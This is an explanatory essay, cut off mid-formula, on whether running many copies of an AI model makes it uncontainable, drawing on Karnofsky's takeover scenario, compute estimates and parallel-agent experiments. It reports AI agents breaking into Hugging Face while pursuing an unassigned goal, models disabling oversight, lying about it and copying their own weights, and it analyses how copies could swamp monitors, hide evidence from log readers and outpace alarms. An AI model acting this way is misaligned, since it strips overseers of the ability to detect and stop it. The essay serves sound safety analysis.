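# The Number of Running Copies and Whether an AI System Can Be Contained

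## What containing an AI system means, and why the number of copies might matter

Containing an artificial intelligence (AI) system means that its developers and public authorities can notice when it acts against their wishes, stop it, and repair the damage. Most writing on whether people could lose this ability focuses on how skilled AI systems might become, particularly whether they might outthink humans. A smaller body of work focuses on the number of copies running. A company can run one copy of an AI model or millions at once, and a model that its developer can easily contain as one copy might be impossible to contain as millions, even if the model itself has not improved.

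### Models, weights and copies

A *model* is a computer program that takes in some input, such as a question or a photograph, and produces an output. Programmers build it as a network of simple processing units with a very large number of connections, rather than writing out the rules it follows. An automated procedure then repeatedly adjusts the strength of each connection until the network's outputs on a vast set of examples are nearly right. The final strengths are the model's *weights*. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with contributions from over 100 experts, calls the adjusting *training* and running the model to get outputs *inference*.

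A model's weights are numbers stored in files, and anyone who has the files and enough suitable chips can run the model on one machine or many. A *copy* is one running instance of the model, with its own task and context, meaning the instructions, documents and earlier steps it works from. Two copies of the same model have the same abilities but may be working on entirely different tasks, and neither has any information about the other unless a person or one of the copies opens a channel between them. Shutting down one copy leaves the others running, and even after every copy is shut down, someone can start the model again from the files. Some developers publish the files for anyone to download, and Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall such an *open-weight* model after its release.

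Running copies takes computing power, most of it from specialised chips in data centres. *Inference compute* is the computing power used to run models rather than train them, and it limits how many copies can run at once.

*Skill per copy* is what one copy can do alone with a stated budget of time and computing power. The budget matters because a model with more computing power for each answer can generate intermediate steps first, which developers have found brings large gains on hard problems in mathematics, programming and science. A developer with a fixed number of chips can therefore run many copies with a small budget each, or fewer copies with a larger one. An *unchanged model* keeps the same weights, and so the same skill per copy, when people deploy it differently.

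By itself, a model only turns inputs into outputs. Developers make it into a *system* by adding other software, such as a chat window. If they add tools that let it create files, act on the web or hand work to other systems with little or no human oversight, the result is an *AI agent*. A copy's *access* is everything it can use, including tools, permissions, credentials such as passwords, network connections and money. Bengio and colleagues distinguish channels, such as an internet connection, from permissions, such as being allowed to run code or make a payment. When discussing containment, one word can cover both, because a copy generally needs both, or a way around whichever is missing, to do anything outside its own machine.

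### A relation between a system and its guards

Whether an AI system is containable depends partly on its circumstances. Just as an army can become outnumbered because the other side grew, a system can stop being containable without any change to its weights. This can happen because its developer started more copies, somebody gave those copies a network connection, or the company moved the staff who used to read the logs to other work.

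Definitions of *loss of control*, the usual term for the failure of containment, differ in how much weight they give to the people trying to contain the system. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on responding to such events, bases its classification on the distinction between costly and impossible. That distinction also matters here, because what counts as costly depends on the resources of whoever is trying to regain control. A system is *uncontainable* only if regaining control is impossible, meaning that no realistic effort by its developer and the authorities could stop it.

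*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses "loss of control" for cases where developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. Taken alone, that would cover a single erratic copy on a disconnected laptop, which the owner can stop by closing the lid. The paper also describes a scale, which it credits to Stix and colleagues, that rates a scenario by how severe its effects are and how hard people would find it to interrupt them. The guards and their number matter because they affect how hard it is to interrupt those effects.

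Containment also differs from *alignment*. A system is aligned with its developers when it robustly pursues the objectives they intend. Uuk and colleagues observe that an aligned system stays controllable, and that safety measures may keep a misaligned one under control too. Any argument based on the number of copies therefore assumes that some of them do something unwanted. If every copy does what its developer intends, the developer, at least, does not need to contain them, however many there are.

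In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, a United Nations scientific panel found that the agents had collectively pursued a goal their developers had not assigned, and that network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response had all failed at once. The first finding concerns the agents and the second concerns their safeguards. A more careful developer could have had a smaller incident with the same model.

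### From Bostrom's three forms to Karnofsky's essay

In *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on machine intellects that far exceed human ones, the philosopher Nick Bostrom separated quantity from skill by distinguishing three forms. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* is a large number of smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing thinking system across many very general fields. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the book, the collective form is especially good at tasks that divide into parts, and can be improved by adding more intellects or organising the existing ones better. Pablo and Leo's summary in *Quality superintelligence* describes a *quality superintelligence* as at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent.

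The three forms correspond roughly to how fast copies work, how many there are and how they are organised, and how skilled each one is. None of them corresponds to access. Bostrom also set a very high bar for the collective form, so a population of copies could fall far short of it and still overwhelm a company's security team.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems could overthrow humanity through their numbers, even if each were only about as capable as a person. Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, sets aside the question of why the systems would turn on people and assumes that they coordinate to do so. He supposes that the first such system can do only roughly what a person working remotely from a computer can do, whereas the familiar version of the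 story relies on intellects far beyond the human. Training the system would take far more computing power than running it, so he estimates that its maker could use the same chips to run several hundred million copies for about a year. The copies could earn money to rent more chips and research ways to run more copies per chip, which would increase their number further. He compares them to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

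Karnofsky also considers a world that runs human-level AI on only a tiny share of the available chips, and he does not think it would be much safer. A single system that could break into enough servers might copy itself, recruit a few human allies and rent more capacity. In his view, the relevant number therefore includes the copies that could run on hardware the system could reach, as well as those already running.

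His conclusion needs strong assumptions, and he calls the scenarios speculative. The copies must match people across more or less all remote work, and they must act together. One objection is that many companies and governments will have AI systems, which would balance one another. He replies that this balance does not help if the systems collectively have goals different from ours and are willing to coordinate. That reply does not hold if only a fraction of the copies misbehave. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Karnofsky also imagines a future in which safe AI systems outnumber dangerous ones and hold them in check, much as the law-abiding majority does with criminals.

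In the same interview, Karnofsky says that one can make the entire case for extreme concern while assuming that AI will never be smarter than a human. Rob Wiblin, the host, thought it a shame that people had rarely made the argument from numbers alone. It has since become more common, though usually combined with other arguments. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" made up of millions of instances of one model, each with internet access and working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Each would also be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, so we can't tell from this example how much of the danger comes from the number of copies. Amodei thinks such a country could have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose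 to, but he rejects the view that it would inevitably, or even probably, choose to.

### The argument in four premises

Without the assumption of human-level skill and without the war against humanity, the argument from numbers comes down to this:

1. What a set of copies gets done depends on how many there are, how fast they work and what access they have, as well as on skill per copy.
2. The people who contain them have a limited capacity to watch, to stop and to repair.
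3. So, at a fixed skill per copy, there may be a number of copies above which containment fails.
4. Deployment can reach that number faster than the capacity to contain grows.

Call the number in the third premise the *containment limit*. It belongs to a given skill, speed and access, and nobody has measured one.

An accountant might use a single copy of a model, with no network connection, to check invoices. She reads each correction it proposes before accepting it. If it produces something strange, she closes the window, and the worst result is a bad spreadsheet. A company might instead run a million copies of the same model continuously as agents, with network connections, passwords to business systems and permission to run code. The weights are identical, so any test of a single copy on the same budget would give the same range of scores. But no staff could read a million logs. An agent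 that took a forbidden shortcut might go unnoticed for days, and a shortcut that worked for one would probably work for many others.

The example is weak as an argument about number because it also changes supervision and access. Very large deployments already exist. Bengio and colleagues put the weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more, which implies an enormous number of separate runs, though not that many at the same moment. Almost all of this use is people reading answers on a screen, and it has not led to loss of control. Large numbers of copies with little access therefore seem containable, but what happens when number and access rise together is still an open question.

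The number of copies that can be contained would have a limit if more copies produced more cases to investigate while the capacity to investigate them stayed fixed. To use invented figures, suppose that each day one copy in 10,000 does something that calls for a human investigation, and that the developer's staff can investigate 20 cases a day. The staff can keep up with at most 200,000 copies. Beyond that, the backlog grows every day, however good the staff are. In general, if each copy generates *r* cases a day and the guards can handle *C*, the limit is *C*/*r* copies. Copies that work twice as fast generate cases twice as fast, which halves the limit.

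The main crux is whether *C* grows with the number of copies, because the limit disappears if it does. A developer can make the capacity to watch grow with the deployment by setting AI systems to watch other AI systems, for instance with one monitoring copy for every hundred working copies. There is some evidence that this helps. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology (IST), notes that Hugging Face relied substantially on its own AI-based defences to detect the agents in its systems. But monitors that run on the same weights as the agents they watch may share their blind spots, and in Karnofsky's scenario they side with those agents. Containment also takes more than watching, since somebody still has to decide what to shut down and repair what broke.

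The calculation also treats every case as separate, but if copies cooperate, one missed case may matter more than a thousand minor ones. However, a developer that runs every copy on its own servers can stop them all with one decision, however many there are. Karnofsky responds that a large population of copies would probably find a way to secure itself against shutdown.

IST ran tabletop exercises in April and June 2025 about a fast-moving loss of control at an AI company, and concluded that monitoring and response lagged well behind the abilities of current and near-future models. Exercises of this kind reveal gaps in planning, which supports the premise that today's guards have limited capacity, but they do not measure how many copies a response team could handle.

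The number of running copies could grow faster than people's capacity to oversee them, because starting another copy takes chips and a command, while training an investigator or setting up an authority takes months or years. Karnofsky told Wiblin that "too fast" was his central theme, and that he would be tempted to work on other problems if the world could adapt to AI as events unfolded. Competition also gives companies a reason to let this gap widen. Bengio and colleagues describe pressure to cut back on safeguards, such as limits on access, when these cost money or time.

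### The International AI Safety Report on today's systems

In a February 2026 report based on evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that loss of control would require AI systems to have sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them to undermine control, and a deployment environment that gives them the opportunity. They judged that systems at the time showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. They found that experts disagreed widely about the likelihood of such scenarios, with some considering human extinction a plausible outcome and others considering the whole scenario implausible.

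The evidence behind the judgement came mostly from laboratories. Models that researchers had told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. In at least one study, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights to a new server. But models could not reliably complete the steps needed to replicate in the real world, such as passing cloud providers' identity checks, and agents lost track of their progress on long tasks. Loss of control would require a system to combine several such capabilities over extended periods, and no system was close to doing that.

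The number of copies plays a small part in this assessment. The definition of loss of control allows for "one or more" systems, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes scenarios that range from a single system to many. But the three features of a deployment environment that Bengio and colleagues single out are access, permissions and the importance of the processes the system touches. The number of copies appears chiefly under replication, as something a system might one day increase on its own. Karnofsky expected that, by default, people would make the copies because doing so is profitable, in which case an identity check at a cloud provider is no obstacle.

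The judgement also predates the attack on Hugging Face. In September 2026 the UN panel co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio published its assessment of that incident. In the UN's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it had all come together in a real system outside the laboratory. People stopped the incident, and the panel does not predict severe loss of control, but it found that stopping this one gives no assurance about more capable agents.

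Uuk and colleagues read the research literature more sceptically in October 2026. They reviewed 19 studies for evidence of eight properties that threat models link to loss of control, such as deception and self-preservation, and rated the overall case "weakly plausible". This rating grades the quality of the evidence and is not a probability. They rated autonomous replication only "speculative" because the two available studies conflicted. No study had high external validity, meaning that none gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in deployment. The systems studied date from mid-2025 or earlier, which the reviewers consider a generation behind the frontier. The eight properties concern a model's capabilities and tendencies, and the review did not cover how many copies a developer chooses to run.

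## How many copies a given amount of computing power can run

Guards who can handle *C* cases a day lose track at *C*/*r* copies, but only if somebody has the chips to run that many. The number of copies a set of chips can run is the computing power available divided by the computing power one copy uses. Published estimates all use some version of this division, and they range from about 20,000 to several hundred million. They differ so much because nobody is sure how much computing power a copy needs to match a person, and because some people count copies while others count the human labour that copies could replace.

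### Training once and running many times

Chips train and run models by doing huge numbers of small calculations, mostly multiplications and additions, called *floating-point operations*. Training a model takes a certain total number of these operations, while running a copy takes a certain number every second.

Karnofsky needed one figure of each kind for the several hundred million copies in his Cold Takes essay. He took both from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on the computing that human-level AI might need, and adjusted them to fit an early arrival, around 2036. He supposed that training takes about 10³⁰ operations (a 1 followed by 30 zeros) and that running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ a second:

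10³⁰ operations ÷ 10¹⁴ operations per second = 10¹⁶ seconds

A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so 10¹⁶ seconds is enough to run one copy for a little over 300 million years, or about 300 million copies for a year each. If the training took only four months, the same chips could perform another 10³⁰ operations in the next four months, and the company could run about 950 million copies at once over that time.

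Karnofsky's figure for the computing power needed to run one copy is about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, which he considers well within her margin of error. With her figure and the same training run, the count falls to about 30 million copies. He says that using her central estimates for everything would raise the count, though human-level AI would then arrive later.

No company has the chips for such a training run. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) expected a leading AI company to do about 10²⁸ operations in 2025, for all purposes. At that rate, Karnofsky's training run would take a hundred years. If the company had already owned his human-level model and had stopped all its other work, its 2025 computing power could have run about 3 million copies for a year.

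### From chips to tokens to workers

In October 2025, Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks trends in AI, made an estimate for an existing model, OpenAI's GPT-5. Language models read and write text in tokens, units a little shorter than a word. Epoch first worked out how many tokens OpenAI's chips could produce in a day, then how many tokens make up a person's working day.

Epoch AI used reporting by The Information to estimate that OpenAI's total computing power equaled that of about 1.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. About 44% of this, or 480,000 H100-equivalents, went to running models, and the rest to training and experiments. Chips that run models are often idle, for instance while data arrives from memory, so Epoch AI assumed that they do only 5% to 30% of the work they could do in theory. At that rate, they would perform about 10²⁵ operations a day.

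Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 uses between 50 billion and 300 billion of its weights to produce each token, at two operations per weight. A token therefore takes 100 billion to 600 billion operations, so 10²⁵ operations a day are enough for roughly 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens.

An estimate based on usage was similar. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day, which at 4,000 tokens each is 16 trillion tokens. Epoch AI added another 4 trillion for companies that build GPT-5 into their own products, for a total of 20 trillion. Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. This is at least plausible, since Google's models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or a little over 30 trillion a day.

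How many of these tokens are worth a day of human work is much less certain. Epoch AI tried two conversions:

- People think at about 380 words a minute. Over an eight-hour day that makes some 180,000 words, or 240,000 tokens, and 19 trillion divided by 240,000 is about 80 million workers.
- METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI agents can do, has timed people on software tasks such as debugging a program. On a task that takes a person an hour, GPT-5 typically uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens. Eight hours of such tasks would take it 800,000 to 8 million, which gives between 2.4 million and 24 million workers.

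The first conversion assumes that a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought, which Epoch AI doubted. The second conversion is better supported but covers only software. Epoch AI also noted that the rate varies widely between tasks. For example, GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person would need in thought. Its combined estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. For comparison, the world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff.

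An older method compares the computing power of chips with that of human brains instead of counting tokens. If a brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is a rough guess, then 10²⁵ operations a day correspond to about 116,000 brains, about a sixtieth of Epoch AI's 7 million. With Karnofsky's 10¹⁴ operations a second, the same chips correspond to about 1.2 million brains. We can't learn much about GPT-5 from either figure, because it is far better than a person at some tasks and useless at others, however many operations the brain does.

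Milkweed's *Compute as People* bases its estimate on prices instead. It starts from METR's finding that about $80 of model use, at the prices developers charge, matched 13 hours of human work. That is roughly $6 per human hour, about half the hourly rent of an H100, so one running H100 does the work of two experts. Milkweed then takes Nvidia's installed stock at the end of 2024, about 4 million H100-equivalents, as the world's total, which gives 8 million workers. He points out that even if AI could do all knowledge work, this would add only about 1% to a global workforce of roughly a billion knowledge workers.

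Milkweed's 8 million workers work around the clock, while Epoch AI's 7 million work eight-hour days. Converted to eight-hour days, his figure for the world becomes 24 million, and his method would give about 3 million workers for OpenAI's 480,000 H100-equivalents. This is within a factor of three of Epoch AI's median, but both estimates rely on METR's software tasks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

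The estimate also depends on which tokens we count. Milkweed cites a paper on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, in which AI agents wrote about half a million tokens in an eight-hour run but read about 29 million, because an agent repeatedly rereads its instructions and earlier steps. Dividing 19 trillion by all the tokens such an agent handles gives OpenAI about 640,000 workers, while dividing by only those it writes gives about 38 million. Reading a token takes less computing power than writing one, so the true figure lies somewhere between, and Epoch AI's wide interval is justified.

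These numbers are also out of date. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI's computing power was growing about fourfold a year. With four times the chips and everything else the same, Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million would become 28 million. Much of the world's AI computing power is outside the leading companies, and a model whose weights had leaked could run on that too.

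### Copies and speed

A human-equivalent worker is a measure of output, but the people guarding an AI system have to keep track of copies. Nineteen trillion tokens a day is about 220 million a second. If each copy writes 100 tokens a second, a speed Dean uses for 2024 models, about 2.2 million copies are running at any moment. Each does the work of about three people because it never stops. Most of those copies would be ChatGPT answering users. A 4,000-token reply takes 40 seconds at that speed, and then the copy is gone until the user writes again.

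A company can choose how to divide its chips between many slow copies and a few fast ones. One set of weights loaded into a chip's memory can serve many copies at once, but each copy also needs memory for its own context. Dean worked through an example with 1,000 chips of a specialised kind that he expected a leading company to have in 2027, together equal to about 100,000 H100s in processing power. They run a model with 10 trillion weights:

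- With one set of weights on each chip and the remaining memory full of contexts, the 1,000 chips run 440,000 copies, each at 45 tokens a second.
- With each set of weights spread over ten chips and only ten copies sharing it, they run 1,000 copies, each at 1,350 tokens a second.

In the second arrangement each copy is 30 times faster, but there are 440 times fewer copies, so total output falls to about a fifteenth. The same chips can therefore run very different numbers of copies of the same model. Dean also assumed that a copy holds 20,000 tokens of context on average. An agent that works for hours on a large codebase may hold many times more, and ten times the context would cut the 440,000 copies to roughly a tenth.

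Using calculations of this kind, Dean forecast in April 2025 that by the end of 2027 a leading AI company could run about 1 million copies of a superintelligent system at 50 times human thinking speed, on 6% of its computing power. His quarterly table gives somewhat lower figures for the same date, 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second. Dean describes his figures for how a company would divide its computing power as a best guess. The forecast also assumes the very fast progress of the *AI 2027* scenario, in which AI systems doing research shrink the most capable model from 10 trillion weights to 2 trillion within the year, so it does not estimate what chips can do with an unchanged model.

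Dividing each result by the chips behind it makes the estimates easier to compare:

| Estimate | H100-equivalents | Result | Per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, from tokens, 2025 | 480,000 | 7 million workers (eight-hour days) | about 15 workers |
| Epoch AI, from brains, 2025 | 480,000 | about 116,000 brains | about 0.24 brains |
| Milkweed, from prices, end of 2024 | 4 million | 24 million workers (eight-hour days) | 6 workers |
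| Dean, forecast for end of 2027 | about 1 million | 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second | about 0.6 copies |

By Epoch AI's measure of thinking speed, each copy in the last row produces as many tokens in a day as about 150 people, so even a small number of copies matches the output of a much larger number of people.

### The agents Anthropic runs

These estimates describe how many copies chips could run, but Anthropic has also published a count of the agents it does run. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, a September 2026 Reuters report by Soni, puts the count at about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on the company's main internal platform. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. If nearly all of those decisions came from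 this platform, each running agent averaged about 45 an hour, or one every 80 seconds.

Thirty thousand is tiny next to 7 million. Part of the gap exists because Anthropic's figure leaves out agents on its other platforms and all the agents its customers run, which could be far more numerous. It is also a count of agents, not of human-equivalent workers. Even so, it is a tenth of the 300,000 research copies that Dean forecast for a leading company in the first quarter of 2027, a few months later.

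Chips probably don't explain the rest. At 100 tokens a second, 30,000 agents would write about 260 billion tokens a day, a little over 1% of what Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's chips were producing a year earlier. Anthropic's internal models may well be larger and more expensive per token, and its customers want the same chips. But a company with enough chips to run far more agents may have no use for the extra agents if people can't find tasks for them or check their work. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

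This is mildly reassuring for containment, because a company that runs only as many agents as its staff can supervise will stay below its containment limit. But if the company stopped caring about supervision and let agents approve each other's work, it would remove this bottleneck and could multiply the number of agents without buying more chips.

### If each copy has to think for a long time

The calculations so far assume that a copy that matches a person takes fairly little computing power to run. That may be wrong for the most capable systems. Since a copy's skill depends on how much computing power it uses, the first system to match top human experts might need a very large amount for each task. The chips that trained it would then run far fewer copies than Karnofsky supposed.

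The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt put numbers on this in a comment titled *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*. He supposed that AI systems reach the level of top experts in about three years, at ten times the cost of a human expert. OpenAI was then spending about $5 billion a year on computing, or $570,000 an hour. If that spending tripled every year, it would reach $15 million an hour after three years. A human expert costs about $300 an hour, so:

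- $15 million an hour would pay for 50,000 experts at human cost.
- At ten times human cost, it pays for 5,000 copies.
- Each copy works around the clock, about four times as many hours as a person, which makes 20,000 human equivalents.

Karnofsky's 300 million copies is 15,000 times as many as the 20,000 here. For containment, the 5,000 matters more than the 20,000. At the invented rate of one case a day for every 10,000 copies, 5,000 copies would give investigators one case every two days, which a small team could handle. Each case might be much harder, though, if the copy behind it were as good as a top security expert.

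Greenblatt replies that running costs fall quickly. OpenAI trained GPT-4o mini, a small model, roughly a year and a half after GPT-4. It was about 100 times cheaper and, in his view, about as capable overall, so costs fell about 20-fold a year. He admits that he picked a striking case, but he expects AI systems doing research to speed up the decline. If the number of human equivalents grew 50-fold a year, 20,000 would become a million in one year. At 20-fold, it would take about 16 months. Asked in the discussion how long the shortage would last, he said that three months or less seemed plausible. Reaching millions that soon would require costs to fall far faster than in his calculation, so the three-month estimate depends on his expectation that AI will greatly accelerate AI research.

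Milkweed reports a similar trend. The price of a million tokens at GPT-4's level of skill fell from roughly $40 to $0.10 in less than two years, a 400-fold drop, which is again at least 20-fold a year. Both men were looking at GPT-4 and its cheaper successors, so they described the same trend.

For tasks that models can already do, the shortage has mostly passed. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5's tokens for an hour-long debugging task cost $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for a software engineer. Milkweed reports that in METR's study, more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a person would have cost. Greenblatt's assumption of ten times human cost applies to a skill level that models had only just become able to reach, which is when the objection is strongest.

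However, most of the fall in the price of a given skill came from smaller models that caught up with larger ones. GPT-4o mini, for example, is a different model from GPT-4, with different weights. The cost of running an unchanged model falls more slowly, through better chips and better software for serving it. Greenblatt puts the hardware part at perhaps 1.5-fold a year. The faster rate is relevant to guards who worry about a particular level of skill, whichever model provides it, while the slower rate is relevant to how quickly the number of copies of one fixed model can grow.

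The other reason is that chips can be scarce even when tokens are cheap. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found in May 2026 that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A company that wanted to run a million extra agents would have to take chips from paying customers or outbid other companies for them. It could still afford to if the agents earned enough.

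A long thinking budget also does not necessarily make a system easier to contain. Greenblatt points out that by the time expert-level copies are cheap and plentiful, the same money will buy a smaller number of copies that are substantially better than any expert. A developer could run both kinds together. Whether it would choose to do so depends on how much skill each extra dollar of thinking adds, because for many tasks it may be better to run ten quick copies than one slow one.

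### Why a human-equivalent worker is not a worker

Epoch AI warns against treating the figure of 7 million workers as 7 million employees, because it covers only tasks that GPT-5 can already do. A task that the model fails however many tokens it uses has no exchange rate, so the calculation excludes it. If a job consists of ten tasks and the model can do nine of them, 7 million human equivalents could do those nine tasks for millions of people, but they couldn't do the whole job of even one person because the tenth task would remain undone.

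The missing tasks also limit how much automating the others speeds up a project. If AI did nine-tenths of a project instantly and people did the last tenth at their usual pace, the project would go only ten times faster, however many copies worked on the first part. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and The Decoder uses it to explain why human code review now holds Anthropic back.

By Anthropic's own figures, its agents are far from being independent employees. The company says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. On Anthropic's scale, according to Mint, "leads" means that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. At the next level up, the AI would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and build, test and release the solution without a person. Anthropic rated none of the work it measured at that level.

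METR investigated Anthropic's internal research for 11 weeks and published its findings in November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR concluded that human researchers remained in control and that much of the speed-up came from their use of models as research assistants, though it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. Staff who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive with it, on average. Judged by benchmark scores, Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. The productivity figure comes from informal polls, and people tend to overrate tools they like. Even if it is accurate, most of the gain in researchers' productivity did not translate into faster model improvement.

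Some people think human equivalents are a misleading measure. In the discussion under Greenblatt's comment, one participant argued that an AI system might be 10% better than people at conceptual work and 1,000% better at work that many copies can do in parallel, so no single number describes it. Greenblatt answered that once a system beats experts at everything, the number of human equivalents is at least a lower bound. That answer doesn't apply to today's models, which still fail at tasks that people find easy.

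To contain an AI system, we need to know how many copies can do the tasks that would defeat the guards, not whether a copy could replace an accountant. Those tasks include finding security holes, writing code to exploit them, and hiding the evidence from the people reading the logs. They are mostly software tasks, close to the ones METR timed, and for them the estimates of millions of copies may not be far off. But to set itself up outside the company, a copy also has to do things that have been hard for models, such as passing a cloud provider's identity check. A million attempts achieve no more than one if every copy fails that check for the same reason, but if each copy fails by chance, a success rate of one in a thousand might be enough.

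## When many copies can do what one copy cannot

The first premise of the argument from numbers is that what a set of copies gets done depends partly on how many there are. To test this, we can hold a model's weights, speed and access fixed and change only how many copies run. Extra copies might retry a task after others have failed, split a job, or share what they find.

### Trying again until one copy succeeds

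Suppose a task is so hard that a copy succeeds only 1% of the time. One hundred independent copies all fail with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so at least one of them succeeds 63% of the time. With 500 copies, the chance of at least one success is over 99%. In general, if *n* independent copies each succeed with probability *p*, the chance is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The same formula covers rare things that a developer does not want, such as a copy that breaks a rule.

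Brown and colleagues tested repeated attempts in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). An open-weight model fixed 15.9% of a set of real software bugs with one attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts at each, which beat the best single-attempt system of the time. That is a large gain, but much less than the formula predicts. If every attempt at every bug had an independent 15.9% chance of success, 250 attempts would fix practically all of them. The model must have had a fair chance on some bugs and almost none on others, where more attempts helped little.

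Blind spots like this make average success rates misleading. Suppose one company in ten runs software with a flaw that the model has a 10% chance of exploiting per try, and the model has no chance against the other nine. Averaged over companies, a copy succeeds 1% of the time. But if 500 copies all attack one company picked at random, the chance that any of them gets in is only about 10%, because nine times in ten the company doesn't have the flaw. If each copy attacks a different company, the chance that at least one gets in is back above 99%, so extra copies help much more when they can reach many targets.

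The copies also need a way to recognise success. A copy that breaks into a server can tell it succeeded because it can now read the files, but a copy that tries to hide evidence from the people reading the logs gets no such signal. The copies therefore cannot pick the best of a hundred attempts at hiding evidence.

Failed attempts can also give the copies away. Suppose they try one after another, and each failure has a probability *d* of alerting guards who then stop every copy. The chance that a success comes before the alarm is at most

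*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

however many copies are waiting their turn. With a 1% chance of success and a 10% chance of alerting the guards, this is about 9%. The copies can only beat that figure if many of them try at once, before the guards can react.

### How many independent tries a set of copies amounts to

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a hundred copies may be worth far fewer than a hundred independent tries. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, estimated how many fewer. They used a formula that statisticians apply to surveys in which people from the same place give similar answers:

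effective copies = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *ρ* (rho) is 0 if the copies answer independently and 1 if they always agree. If *ρ* stays at 0.1 as the team grows, the number of effective copies never rises above ten.

In one experiment, teams of up to 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, answered exam questions. Each copy answered alone, then read all the other answers and revised its own twice. On hard multiple-choice questions, 30 debating copies amounted to about 1.2 independent ones. The copies had agreed almost completely before they read anything, so the debate had little diversity left to remove. On mathematics problems, where a wrong answer can be any number, 30 debating copies amounted to about 1.8 independent ones. Copies that only reconsidered their own answers amounted to about 6, so reading each other's answers made the team less diverse.

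On the same mathematics problems, copies that never communicated became less correlated as the team grew. If that trend continued beyond the 30 copies tested, a million copies would amount to about 74 independent ones, but that is a long extrapolation from a small model. Of the changes Bertalanič and Fortuna tried, only mixing different models in one team raised the ceiling.

Nearly all the tests used small models giving short answers, and they measured how varied a team's answers are. With repeated tries, one unusual copy may be enough, so 74 probably underestimates what a million copies could find.

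### How far repeated tries can reach

An experiment from November 2026 tested work closer to the kind that matters for containment. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) set agents 12 long tasks, including speeding up programs for graphics chips, checking a mathematical proof by computer and exploiting a flaw in a web browser. Each agent ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, and had 12 hours and a scoring program it could call at any time. They ran about 100 agents working alone on each task. The best of 50 agents achieved 81% to 100% of the improvement from running 100.

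They explain this with a simple statistical model. If scores follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the expected best score among *N* independent agents is

*μ* + *σa*

where *a* is the average highest value among *N* draws from a standard bell curve. It is about 1.5 for 10 draws, 2.5 for 100 and 4.9 for a million.

The browser task scores progress towards a working exploit on a scale from 0 to 16. Lone agents averaged 3.75, with a standard deviation of 0.75. The formula predicts that the best of 100 agents will score about 5.6 and the best of a million about 7.4, so running ten thousand times as many agents raises the best score by less than two points. The formula matched the measured curve well on this task, but nobody has checked it beyond about 100 agents, and the prediction for a million depends on runs too rare to measure with a sample of 100.

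If scores did follow a bell curve, running more copies would make a system much more dangerous if one copy could already do the dangerous thing occasionally, but would add very little if the task were far beyond it. Suppose a break-in requires a score of 6, which a lone agent reaches about once in 740 tries. At least one of 1,000 agents would then succeed about three times in four. If the break-in required a score of 9, which a lone agent reaches about once in a trillion tries, even a million agents would almost certainly fail.

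### Splitting one job between copies

Amdahl's law, which limits how far AI can speed up a project while people still do part of it, applies equally to a job that copies do entirely by themselves. If a share *s* of a job must happen in sequence and *n* copies can split the rest evenly, the job goes faster by a factor of

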